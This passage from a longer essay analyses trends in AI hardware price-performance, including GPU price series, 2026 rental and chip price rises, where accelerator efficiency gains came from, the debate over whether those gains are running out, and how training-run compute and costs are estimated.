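A year later, AI Impacts published a second study, *2019 Recent Trends in GPU Price per FLOPS*, which found that the rate of progress depended heavily on the type of operation. A tenfold gain took about 17 years for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations, and only 5 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step, which is most of what a neural network needs. All three figures describe GPUs over roughly the same period. Progress was slow enough to support Brooks for general arithmetic, but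 about as fast as on Sutton's old slide for the arithmetic that matters to AI.

Economists also disagreed about how fast the prices of ordinary processors were falling. In the official US producer price index, those prices had almost stopped falling. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018) that the index had become misleading because Intel had changed how it set prices.

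The index compared the price of each model with the price of the same model a few months earlier. Suppose Intel sold a chip for $300 and then released one that was 1.5 times as fast for the same price. Until the mid-2000s, Intel would typically have cut the older chip's price to about $200, and the index would have recorded a fall of a third. Later, Intel tended to leave the older chip's list price alone, so the index recorded no change even though $300 now bought 50 percent more performance. Byrne and his colleagues instead estimated prices from the performance of newly released chips, and found that prices fell by around 40 percent a year between 2009 and 2013, which means a dollar bought about two-thirds more each year. Their data end too early to cover the years just before Brooks wrote, but their findings are a good reason to distrust any series in which prices seem to stop falling.

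In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Their paper, *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. For the models that machine-learning researchers typically used, it doubled every 2.1 years, though this estimate is less certain. Both rates are much faster than AI Impacts' figure for 32-bit speed.

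| Series | What it measures | Doubling time | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 32-bit operations | 5.1 years | 2.0-fold |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 16-bit operations | 3.0 years | 3.2-fold |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | 16-bit multiply-and-add | 1.5 years | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 32-bit operations, all GPUs | 2.5 years | 4-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 32-bit operations, GPUs used for machine learning | 2.1 years | 5.3-fold |

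All of these rates are much faster than a doubling every twenty years, but they vary widely. In 2019, a careful reader could reasonably have expected the same money to buy either twice or ten times as much computation after five years.

### Average purchases since 2023

All of these series treat a chip that sold in small numbers the same as one that filled data centers. Epoch AI's newest series weights chips by the money spent on them. It covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon (a Chinese chip designer), and calculates for each quarter:

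average price-performance = sum of (speed × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Speed here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same speed by this measure in both formats, so switching to a shorter format does not by itself raise the speed recorded in the series.

In constant 2025 dollars, the average rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar at the start of 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters grows by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, price-performance doubles every 1.7 years and grows about sevenfold in five, a little slower than the rate on Sutton's old slide.

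The growth was very uneven. The averages in the table below are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for spending on each chip and its price-performance. Nvidia's Blackwell chips succeeded its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

| Quarter | Average price-performance (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023, third | 0.87 | 0% |
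| 2024, first | 0.94 | 0% |
| 2024, third | 1.03 | 0% |
| 2024, fourth | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025, first | 1.60 | 47% |
| 2025, second | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025, third | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025, fourth | 2.32 | 79% |

From 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year, because buyers were spending most of their money on the same chip, whose price fell slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Price-performance then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Someone who ran the same calculation in the summer of 2024 would have reported that progress had nearly stopped.

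This makes the 49 percent figure less certain than its interval suggests. The data cover twelve quarters, but most of the growth comes from one change of generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year, because the fitted curve is steeper than the line between the two ends. A longer comparison is more reassuring. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, which makes it 37 times more cost-effective. Over nine years, that is also 49 percent a year. This compares only two chips, but they are several generations apart.

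The best price-performance in the data did not improve from the third quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, while the average more than doubled. Google's TPU v6e had the highest price-performance when it first appeared, at 5.7 on the table's scale, and was still the best at the end of 2025, at 5.9. The small rise was due only to inflation. Part of the growth in the average came from buyers catching up with what was already possible, although most of them could not have bought Google's chip at that price.

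That is because Google and Amazon did not sell their chips directly in this period. Epoch AI uses what they paid their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. This makes the TPU look much better by comparison. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of production, is about 75 percent. If the same margin applies to the GB300, Nvidia makes it for about a quarter of its price, and at that cost its price-performance would be about 9, well above the TPU's. The difference in pricing affects the growth rate less. For Nvidia's main chips alone (leaving out those it designed for China), price-performance grew by about 46 percent a year between the first quarter and the last, slightly faster than the average for all chips.

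The series has other limits. It uses peak speeds, and its prices cover the chip module but not the server around it, the network or the building. These are expensive. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $60 billion, of which Nvidia could receive about $40 billion for chips, processors and networking together. The series also gives most chips the same price in every quarter, so it misses later discounts and surcharges. Its data stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives 49 percent, but that figure doesn't reflect what buyers paid in 2026.

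### Rents and prices in 2026

Through 2025, renters probably saw faster progress than the purchase-price series shows. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, surveys more than 100 providers and customers about contract prices. It also arranges some rentals itself, so it has a stake in the market. Its price history, published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, indicates that a one-year H100 contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The midpoint of the range fell by 44 percent, while Epoch AI's purchase price for the same chip fell by 13 percent.

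The trend then reversed, and by March 2026 a one-year contract cost about $2.35, 38 percent more than five months earlier. SemiAnalysis's composite index of advertised hourly prices stayed near $2.80 from October to March, even though hourly H100s had sold out by February. Providers rarely change their hourly rates, so in a shortage the chips sell out before prices rise.

Nvidia has also reported rising rents for its chips. In May 2026 Colette Kress, its finance chief, said that rents had risen that year by 20 percent for the H100 and by 15 percent for the A100, a chip from 2020 (Duprey, 2026, *What Nvidia's CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*). In November she said that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch (王 and 谭, 2026, *直击英伟达财报电话会*). Nvidia has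 an interest in such figures, because lenders finance data centers more readily if old chips hold their value. "Up to twice" is also a maximum, and the size of the increase depends on when the customer signed. A lease from October 2025 could double in price and still cost no more than some leases from early 2023.

Even so, a customer who rented the same chip in late 2025 and again in late 2026 very probably got less computation per dollar the second time. At a growth rate of 49 percent a year, the 38 percent rise in H100 rents cancels about ten months of progress, and the 60 percent rise in B300 rents cancels about fourteen.

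Purchase prices were also rising, though by less. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, describes notices from server builders to large customers. Servers with Nvidia chips would in many cases cost over 15 percent more from early 2027, mainly because memory had become expensive. A single rise of 15 percent cancels about four months of the trend. A rise of that size every year would cut annual growth from 49 percent to about 30 percent.

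Other changes in 2026 may have made computation cheaper. Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, its next generation of AI systems, and sold nearly $20 billion worth in the quarter that ended in October. If Rubin's speed has risen by more than its price, Epoch AI's average will jump again once it includes 2026, even while customers pay more to rent older chips. Kress also said in November that the price of tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge, had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May. That doesn't show that computation became cheaper, because a company can also cut its price per token by using a model that needs fewer operations or by accepting a smaller profit.

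### Rising costs or a shortage

Brooks's objection would gain support if prices rose in 2026 because chips had become harder to make. It would gain much less if buyers were bidding for a limited supply. The relation between price and gross margin helps to distinguish the two:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

If production costs rise and margins stay put or shrink, the higher price reflects cost. If margins grow, somebody is profiting from scarcity.

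Nvidia's figures appear to show rising costs. In August the company complained of "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and forecast that its gross margin would fall from 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent around the end of the year. It expected the margin to recover to 72 or 73 percent in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027), once higher prices took effect. The fall had hardly begun by October, when Nvidia reported a quarterly margin of 74.8 percent. *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* (박, 2026) explains that the recovery is delayed because Nvidia cannot easily reprice orders it has already agreed, so it is absorbing the cost for now.

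Suppose Nvidia sells $100 of equipment that costs $25 to produce. If the production cost rises to $28.50 and the price stays the same, the margin falls to 71.5 percent. If Nvidia then adds $3.50 to the price, the margin becomes 72.5 percent, the middle of its forecast for fiscal 2028. The forecast is therefore consistent with Nvidia passing on its extra costs and no more. This is a rough check, because new products also affect the margin. If memory prices keep climbing, as Nvidia expects, it would have to raise prices by more than its costs increase to hold the margin at 72.5 percent.

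But what Nvidia spends on memory is revenue for memory manufacturers. In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach about four and five times their level of a year before. The cost of making the same memory chip cannot plausibly have quadrupled in a year, so most of the increase must be extra profit that scarcity has brought Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make most of the world's memory. Nvidia attributed the scarcity largely to the construction of AI data centers. SemiAnalysis also found that server makers were raising prices by much more than their costs had risen.

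TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, is a more mixed case. *TSMC does not rule out price rises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's finance chief told the BBC in June that inflation was raising its costs, and ruled out sudden "fourfold, fivefold" price increases. Its chairman had told shareholders that he would "like" to raise prices. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) relays a report that the company planned to raise its basic prices for advanced chips by 5 to 10 percent in 2027, and to charge a further 10 to 15 percent to customers who wanted more capacity than they had originally ordered. The basic increase may well reflect higher costs. The surcharge looks like a response to scarce capacity, since an additional wafer (the disc of silicon from which chips are cut) should not cost that much more to process than the others. By November,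 designers who use TSMC and other contract manufacturers were hearing of increases between 10 and over 20 percent, according to *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (TechSpot, 2026), which quotes the market research firm TrendForce blaming both rising manufacturing costs and tight capacity.

Wafer prices matter most for the cost per transistor, the quantity closest to Moore's original argument:

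cost per transistor = price of a wafer ÷ number of working transistors on it

On an unchanged manufacturing process, a 10 percent rise in wafer prices makes each transistor 10 percent more expensive, unless fewer chips turn out faulty. Moving to a denser process can offset this, but the highest transistor density among chips on sale rose by only about 8 percent a year between 2021 and 2025. A 5 to 10 percent rise in wafer prices therefore cancels roughly a year of density gains. For a chip designer, the cost per transistor may have stopped falling for the time being, which is about the closest the price evidence comes to confirming Brooks.

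Higher wafer prices have only a small effect on the price of computation, however. Nvidia's production costs, including wafers, memory and packaging, come to about 25 cents per dollar of sales. If wafer prices rose 10 percent and Nvidia passed on the exact increase, its own prices would rise by less than 2.5 percent. Competition could in principle also push Nvidia's prices down to a quarter of their present level without any technical progress, which would equal about three and a half years of growth at 49 percent a year. That would be a one-time gain, since no company can sell below cost for long.

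Rents on old chips point more clearly to a shortage. Nvidia's customers bought their H100s years ago, so the cost of making those chips cannot explain a higher rent in 2026. Production costs do have some indirect influence, because more expensive new servers make old ones more attractive. But renters are paying more mainly because they cannot get enough newer chips. Nvidia said in August that its customers' forecasts implied its sales would double in the next fiscal year, but that its suppliers would limit growth to about 70 percent. 王 and 谭 report that Nvidia raised the supply-limited figure to about 75 percent in November.

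The two explanations imply different outcomes once factories catch up with demand. If a shortage is keeping prices high, rents on old chips would fall, TSMC would drop its surcharge, and memory makers' prices and margins would fall. If production itself has become more expensive, prices would stay high even when manufacturers had spare capacity and earned ordinary margins. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028, so this test probably won't be possible until 2028 or later.

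Slower growth in transistor density may also make the shortage harder to end. When density doubled every two years, a factory could double its transistor output without processing more wafers. With density growing at 8 percent a year, most of any increase has to come from additional wafers, which require new factories that take years to build. Memory has the same problem because its density is also growing slowly.

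## Chip measurements: where the gains of AI accelerators came from

Between 2023 and 2025, computation per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, while the density of the densest chips grew by only about 8 percent a year. Better chip design must explain much of the difference. Sutton's premise may hold for decades if engineers can keep repeating the same improvement, but if they are removing waste from older designs, it will hold only until the waste is gone.

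### Why a specialized chip does more with each transistor

A general-purpose processor uses very little of its energy for arithmetic. Before it adds two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it, predict which instruction comes next, and retrieve the numbers. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), the slides of a talk to chip engineers, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally reports that one instruction on a simple ARM processor takes 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Adding two 16-bit numbers accounts for 0.032 picojoules of that.

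Neural networks don't need most of this machinery. In matrix multiplication, designers know in advance which numbers will be multiplied and in what order, so one instruction can direct thousands of multipliers and the chip doesn't have to predict what comes next.

The numbers can also be short, because rounding a trained network's weights (the numbers it has learned) often barely changes its answers. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the number of bits in both cuts the work to about a quarter. In Dally's figures for a 45-nanometer process, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. The 8-bit multiplier also needs a twelfth of the area.

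Reading from memory uses more energy than arithmetic. Reading 32 bits from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules, 3,200 times as much as an 8-bit multiplication. An efficient chip therefore has to use each number many times after fetching it.

### One multiplication on a grid

Google's first TPU does this with a square grid of multipliers called a systolic array. Each cell holds one weight. In every clock cycle, a cell multiplies the input from its left by its weight, adds the partial sum from the cell above, and passes the input to the right and the new sum down.

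As an example, a grid of four cells holds the weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. It processes two pairs of inputs, (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first number of each pair enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one cycle later.

| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
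| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = **23** | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = **31** | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = **46** |

The results, (23, 34) for the first pair and (31, 46) for the second, leave the bottom of the grid and are shown in bold. The chip read each input once and used it twice, without sending any partial sums back to memory.

The saving grows with the size of the grid. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a TPU with a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns. When full, the grid reads 256 inputs and performs 65,536 multiplications per cycle. At 700 million cycles per second, that is 92 trillion operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately. The control logic takes up 2 percent of the chip.

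The grid is efficient only if each weight stays in place for many inputs. Loading a new set of weights takes 256 cycles, and fetching them from the separate memory chips can take longer. If only a few inputs are waiting, the multipliers stand idle.

### What Google measured

Google started the project in 2013, after estimating that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centers. The chip was in service 15 months later. It only ran networks that were already trained, and Google kept buying GPUs to train them.

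Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips that Google was using at the time, Intel's 18-core Haswell processor and one of the two dies in Nvidia's K80 GPU. They tested the chips on six networks from Google's services, which represented 95 percent of the TPUs' work. Two were plain layered networks (MLPs), two were for sequences such as text (LSTMs), and two were of a type commonly used for images (CNNs), including one from the Go program AlphaGo.

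| Network | Share of TPU work | GPU speed (Haswell = 1) | TPU speed (Haswell = 1) | TPU speed as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 61% (both MLPs) | 2.5 | 41.0 | 13% |
| MLP1 | | 0.3 | 18.5 | 11% |
| LSTM0 | 29% (both LSTMs) | 0.4 | 3.5 | 4% |
| LSTM1 | | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3% |
| CNN0 | 5% (both CNNs) | 1.6 | 40.3 | 93% |
| CNN1 | | 2.7 | 71.0 | 15% |

The TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the Haswell and 15 times as fast as the GPU, weighted by how much Google used each network. It did 41 to 83 times as much work per watt as the Haswell and 25 to 29 times as much as the GPU, excluding the power used by the server around each accelerator. The ranges depend on how one averages the six networks. Google used power as a stand-in for cost because it would not publish what it pays for chips.

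The TPU's gains did not come from smaller transistors. The TPU and the K80 were both made on 28-nanometer processes, and the Haswell was made on a finer 22-nanometer one. The comparison is therefore unusually clean evidence that design alone can make computation much cheaper.

The comparison does favor the TPU, because the Haswell and the K80 did their arithmetic in floating point while the TPU used 8-bit integers. When Google converted one network to 8 bits on the Haswell, it ran about 3.5 times as fast. If all six networks had sped up as much, the TPU's advantage per watt over the Haswell would have been a factor of 12 to 24, which is still very large. Nvidia's next GPUs also adopted 8-bit arithmetic. In peak operations per watt of rated power, the TPU beat the K80 by a factor of about 66, but it beat the newer P40, which also had smaller transistors, by a factor of only 6.5. All but one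 of the paper's many authors had worked on the TPU.

Brooks had warned that a specialized chip locks the hardware to one network structure. Google's TPU ran three quite different structures, and Jouppi and colleagues say it suited the networks of 2017 as well as those of 2013. But it sped up some networks more than others, and it ran LSTM1 no faster than the GPU did. Memory usually limited its speed. On MLP0, the grid spent 54 percent of its cycles waiting for weights. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed, while a 512 by 512 grid would have made it slightly slower.

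### Nvidia's thousandfold decade

Nvidia says that a single GPU became a thousand times faster at running trained networks in ten years, and its *Heeding Huang's Law* treats this trend as the successor to Moore's law. The figure comes from comparing the 2012 K20X, which performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which performs 4,000 trillion. Dally breaks the gain into four factors.

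Shorter number formats contributed about a 16-fold gain. The K20X used 32-bit numbers because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing, while the H100's figure is for 8-bit numbers. Dally credits each of the two halvings in length with a fourfold gain, because multiplying numbers half as long takes about a quarter of the energy.

Dally attributes a gain of about 12.5-fold to complex instructions. A GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and load its numbers. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, doing 64 multiply-and-adds. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30, so each multiply-and-add uses 2.2 picojoules in total, down from 31.5. This 14-fold reduction is close to Dally's figure.

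Shrinking the manufacturing process from 28 nanometers to 5 contributed only a factor of about 2.5. Sparsity contributed the last factor of two. If engineers set two of every four weights to zero and retrain the network to compensate, the chip can skip the zeros.

Multiplied out:

16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000

The total gain is a ratio of published peak speeds, so anyone can check it. How Dally divides it among its causes depends more on his judgment. For example, the H100's published speed only doubles when the numbers shrink from 16 bits to 8, which suggests that some of the gain he credits to number format came from adding multipliers to the chip.

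Dally works for Nvidia, which sells the chips, and the claim uses the most favorable comparison available. Training has mostly used 16-bit numbers without sparsity, and under those conditions the H100 reaches about 1,000 trillion operations per second, 250 times the K20X's speed. That gain is per chip, not per watt or per dollar. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, while the K80 that Google used, from the same generation as the K20X, was rated at 150 watts per die.

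In a lecture in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally extended the account to a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years. By then, Nvidia's Blackwell chips had moved to 4-bit numbers, and each GPU combined two dies. Dally said "we kind of cheated a little bit" by adding the second die.

### Gains that happen once

| Source of the gain | 2012 to 2023 | Over 12 years, to Blackwell | What remains |
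|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 32 | At most two halvings |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13 | About 1.1-fold |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | Perhaps another doubling |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | Slow but repeatable |
| Two dies per GPU | – | 2 | Repeatable, but each die costs money |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 | |

(Dally gave no figure for complex instructions in 2026, so the 13 is what the other factors leave over.)

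Number format is the easiest source of gains to reason about. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two remain, to 2 bits and then to 1, because a number needs at least one bit. If each halving doubles the speed, the first three gave a factor of 8 and the last two could give a factor of 4. If each halving quadruples the speed, as the energy of multiplication would allow, the last two could give a factor of 16. Both estimates for the last two are optimistic, because a 1-bit number has only two possible values, and it may be impossible to train a good model with such coarse numbers.

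Dally is more hopeful. He pointed out that clever coding can store a symbol in less than one bit on average, and hinted that future Nvidia chips would go well below four. This would reduce the amount of data the chip has to move, but the chip would still have to multiply the numbers after unpacking them. Even at four bits, Nvidia's format already requires extra information to stay accurate. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so the format uses four and a half bits per number. It also cuts off extreme values to represent the common ones more finely, which Dally said makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

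Complex instructions can provide almost no further gain. Dally put the instruction overhead on current GPUs at 11 percent of the useful work, so removing it would make them only 1.11 times as efficient. Sparsity can provide a little more. Keeping only one weight in four would double the gain from sparsity, but Dally's group spent years on irregular patterns of zeros before finding a regular one that hardware could use.

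The manufacturing process can keep contributing as long as transistors improve. Dally's threefold gain in twelve years is a doubling every seven and a half years. For a large chip that runs typical AI workloads, going from 12 nanometers to 3 gives a speed-up of 2.9 times at best, whereas engineers would once have expected eight times. Over a five-year project, a researcher would gain about 60 percent more computation from this source, which is much better than Brooks's 19 percent but too little to justify waiting for faster chips.

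Adding dies is repeatable too, but two dies need about twice the silicon, so this does little for the price of an operation.

A thousandfold gain is ten doublings. Of these, the process supplied 1.3, and number format, complex instructions and sparsity supplied the rest.

### The P100 and the GB300

Epoch AI compared Nvidia's P100 (2016) with its GB300 (2025) and found that the newer chip had 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price, or 37 times as much performance per dollar. This comparison is a better guide to the cost of computation because it includes the price and corrects for number format.

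Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by bit width, so the H100 scores about 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, excluding sparsity. Counting operations alone, with 16-bit numbers on the P100 and 4-bit numbers on the GB300, would raise the gain from 200-fold to about 800-fold.

The correction for number width is incomplete. If halving the width triples the speed, the measure still rises by half. The measure does seem to exclude sparsity, however, because Epoch AI's price and price-performance figures for the H100 imply 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second, which is the chip's value without sparsity.

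The largest one-off gain that the comparison still includes came from the matrix instruction, which the P100 lacked and its 2017 successor, the V100, had. Dally's chart shows peak speed rising almost sixfold between the two chips, from 21.2 to 125 trillion operations per second. Both used 16-bit numbers and were made with a 16-nanometer process, so neither narrower numbers nor a new process can explain the jump.

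If the whole jump was a one-off and the V100 cost no more than the P100, dividing 37 by 5.9 leaves a gain of 6.3 over nine years, which is 23 percent a year, or a doubling every 3.4 years. This is probably too low for the repeatable part of the trend, because if the V100 cost more, the one-off gain per dollar was smaller than 5.9-fold. The 23 percent rate is less than half the headline rate of 49 percent, but computation per dollar would still grow almost threefold during a five-year project.

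### The accelerator wall

In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton predicted that the gains from specialization would run out. They argued that there are only so many ways to map a given calculation onto a given number of transistors. Once engineers have found a nearly optimal one, further gains have to come from better transistors, the source of gains that specialization was meant to replace.

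They tested this by splitting each chip's improvement in two:

measured gain = gain from transistors × specialization return

They estimated the gain that transistors alone should deliver by fitting a model to the data sheets of about 2,600 processors and GPUs. The specialization return was the remaining gain, from sources such as better design or software.

Bitcoin mining was the clearest case. Dedicated mining chips became 510 times as fast per unit of area in a few years. Better transistors account for a factor of 307 and specialization for only 1.7. The big gain from specialization was a one-time gain that came earlier, when miners moved from ordinary processors to dedicated chips. Similarly, frame rates in games rose up to 16-fold over several generations of GPUs, but specialization accounts for a factor of at most 1.6.

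Fuchs and Wentzlaff's results seem to be the reverse of Dally's, in which the manufacturing process hardly matters. They differ partly because Fuchs and Wentzlaff's transistor term includes the gain from having more transistors, while Dally's process factor covers only performance per watt. The rest of the difference comes from the kind of calculation. A Bitcoin miner must get every bit right, so its designers can't shorten the numbers or skip the small ones. Neural networks tolerate both changes, which together account for a factor of 32 in Dally's thousandfold gain.

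Neural networks were the exception in the 2019 study as well. Fuchs and Wentzlaff looked at networks running on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The fastest design for AlexNet was about 24 times as fast as the slowest, and the specialization return had risen as much as sixfold within a few years. They described the field as young and expected its gains to level off as it matured. They projected that performance would rise by a further factor of 2.1 to 3.4 if 5 nanometers proved to be the last manufacturing process.

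That projection is out of date in one respect, because manufacturers went on to 3 nanometers. It also concerns FPGAs, which few companies use to train large models. On Nvidia's GPUs, peak speed for 16-bit numbers without sparsity rose about eightfold between the V100 and the H100, so AI hardware as a whole did not stop improving in 2019. The underlying argument has held up better. Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote on the blog Computer Architecture Today that "optimization gains are non-recurring", and Dally's list of factors since 2012 consists largely of such gains.

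### Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, believes that engineers have nearly used these gains up. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argued that GPU performance per cost had peaked around 2018 and that one or two years of scaling remained. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) He gives a physical reason, which is that a chip has to move numbers between memory and the arithmetic units, and this gets harder to improve. Dettmers made his name with methods for running networks on fewer bits. Dettmers (2026) explains that he left that field in 2024 partly because its returns were diminishing.

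Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied within about a week, and the two debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes Fu's case. Leading training runs, such as DeepSeek-V3's, often reach only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and running a trained model often reaches less than 10 percent. Better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the lost speed. Fu adds that today's models don't yet reflect what the newest hardware can do, because companies trained them on older chips and had yet to make full use of the newest clusters.

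Taken literally, Dettmers's claim that performance per dollar peaked in 2018 is wrong. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 3.6 times as much performance per inflation-adjusted dollar as its A100, released in 2020, and the GB200, an earlier Blackwell chip, delivers about 2.7 times as much. The measure corrects for narrower numbers, and the matrix instruction came in 2017, so most of the gain can't have come from them.

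One generation does fit his description, though the next one, Blackwell, does not. The H100 had 3.2 times the peak speed of the A100 but cost about two and a half times as much, so in 2023 it delivered only about 26 percent more speed per dollar.

Dettmers's forecast is more plausible than his account of the past. Halving the number format twice more might give a factor of four, another step in sparsity a factor of two, and removing the last of the instruction overhead a factor of 1.1. Together these would give about a ninefold gain, or just over three doublings. The peak speed of Nvidia's chips doubled about once a year in the decade Dally describes. At that pace the remaining one-off gains would last about three years, slightly longer than Dettmers allows. Dally said in June 2026 that "some of the easy things have been mined", though he saw room for "a bunch of doublings".

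He has other ideas in reserve, such as storing numbers as logarithms so that the chip can multiply by adding. With four bits, this lowers the worst rounding error from 13 percent to 9 percent. But in an experimental accelerator that Nvidia built, only 47 percent of the energy went into arithmetic, and most of the rest went into moving numbers. Even if arithmetic used no energy, such a chip would be less than twice as efficient as it is now.

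Fu's evidence is good, and Dally's supports it. Nvidia's engineers made the H100 two and a half to three times as fast on MLPerf, a standard set of AI speed tests, in six months by improving only the software. But this gain is also limited, because software can't push a chip past its peak speed. Going from 20 to 40 percent of peak speed doubles the useful computation per dollar. Reaching 100 percent, which nobody expects, would multiply it by five, which is about what growth of 49 percent a year produces in four years.

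Programmers can't eliminate some of the idle time. Google's TPU reached 13 percent of its peak on its most important kind of network because memory couldn't deliver the weights fast enough, and the same problem affects language models today. To produce one token for one user, a GPU has to read every weight it needs and use each in a single multiplication. Serving many users at once lets it use each weight for several users per read, but each user then waits longer. Memory has also improved much less than arithmetic. The H100's memory delivers about 20 times as much data per second as that of a K80 die in Google's servers, while its peak arithmetic speed is more than 1,000 times as high. Low utilization is evidence for Dettmers as well as for Fu, because it partly results from the bottleneck that Dettmers describes.

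The one or two years Dettmers gave end between December 2026 and December 2027. The price-performance of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, will be the first real test of his claim. The useful measure will be bit-operations per dollar, because a higher speed on 4-bit numbers alone could come from the kind of one-off gain that he says is nearly exhausted.

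## Accounts of training runs: how much growth was paid for with larger budgets

If price-performance grows by 49 percent a year, a fixed budget buys about seven times as much computation after five years. The largest training runs have grown much faster. Epoch AI calculates that the computation used to train leading language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) has increased fivefold every year since 2020, or about 3,000-fold in five years. Companies must have covered most of the difference by spending more. Few of them publish what a run cost, so outside researchers have to estimate it.

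### Estimating the size and cost of a run

The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

computation = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a short analysis by the company that later released ChatGPT, works through the example of AlexNet. The network trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed a utilization of 33 percent:

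2 × (1.58 × 10^12) × (5.5 × 86,400 seconds) × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations

A second method counts the operations in the network. Classifying one image takes AlexNet about 0.75 billion multiply-and-adds, each of which is two operations. Learning from an image takes about three times as much arithmetic as classifying it. Training made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, so the total is again just under 5 × 10^17 operations. The two methods agree unusually well here, and OpenAI aimed only for estimates within a factor of two or three.

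Recent runs are harder to estimate because companies disclose less. For GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025, Epoch AI started from a range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a data center in Arizona. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that each chip rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the three low figures gives $130 million, and the three high ones give $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but nobody outside the company knows it to within a factor of two. Growth rates are more reliable, because an error of that size matters little when the models in the data differ by a factor of a million.

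When a company owns its chips, it isn't obvious what a run costs, because the chips are still there afterwards. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charge each run for the value its hardware loses in the meantime. They let hardware lose value as fast as newer chips improve, about 28 percent in the first year, which gives approximately:

hardware cost of a run = value of the hardware at the start × training time in years × 0.32

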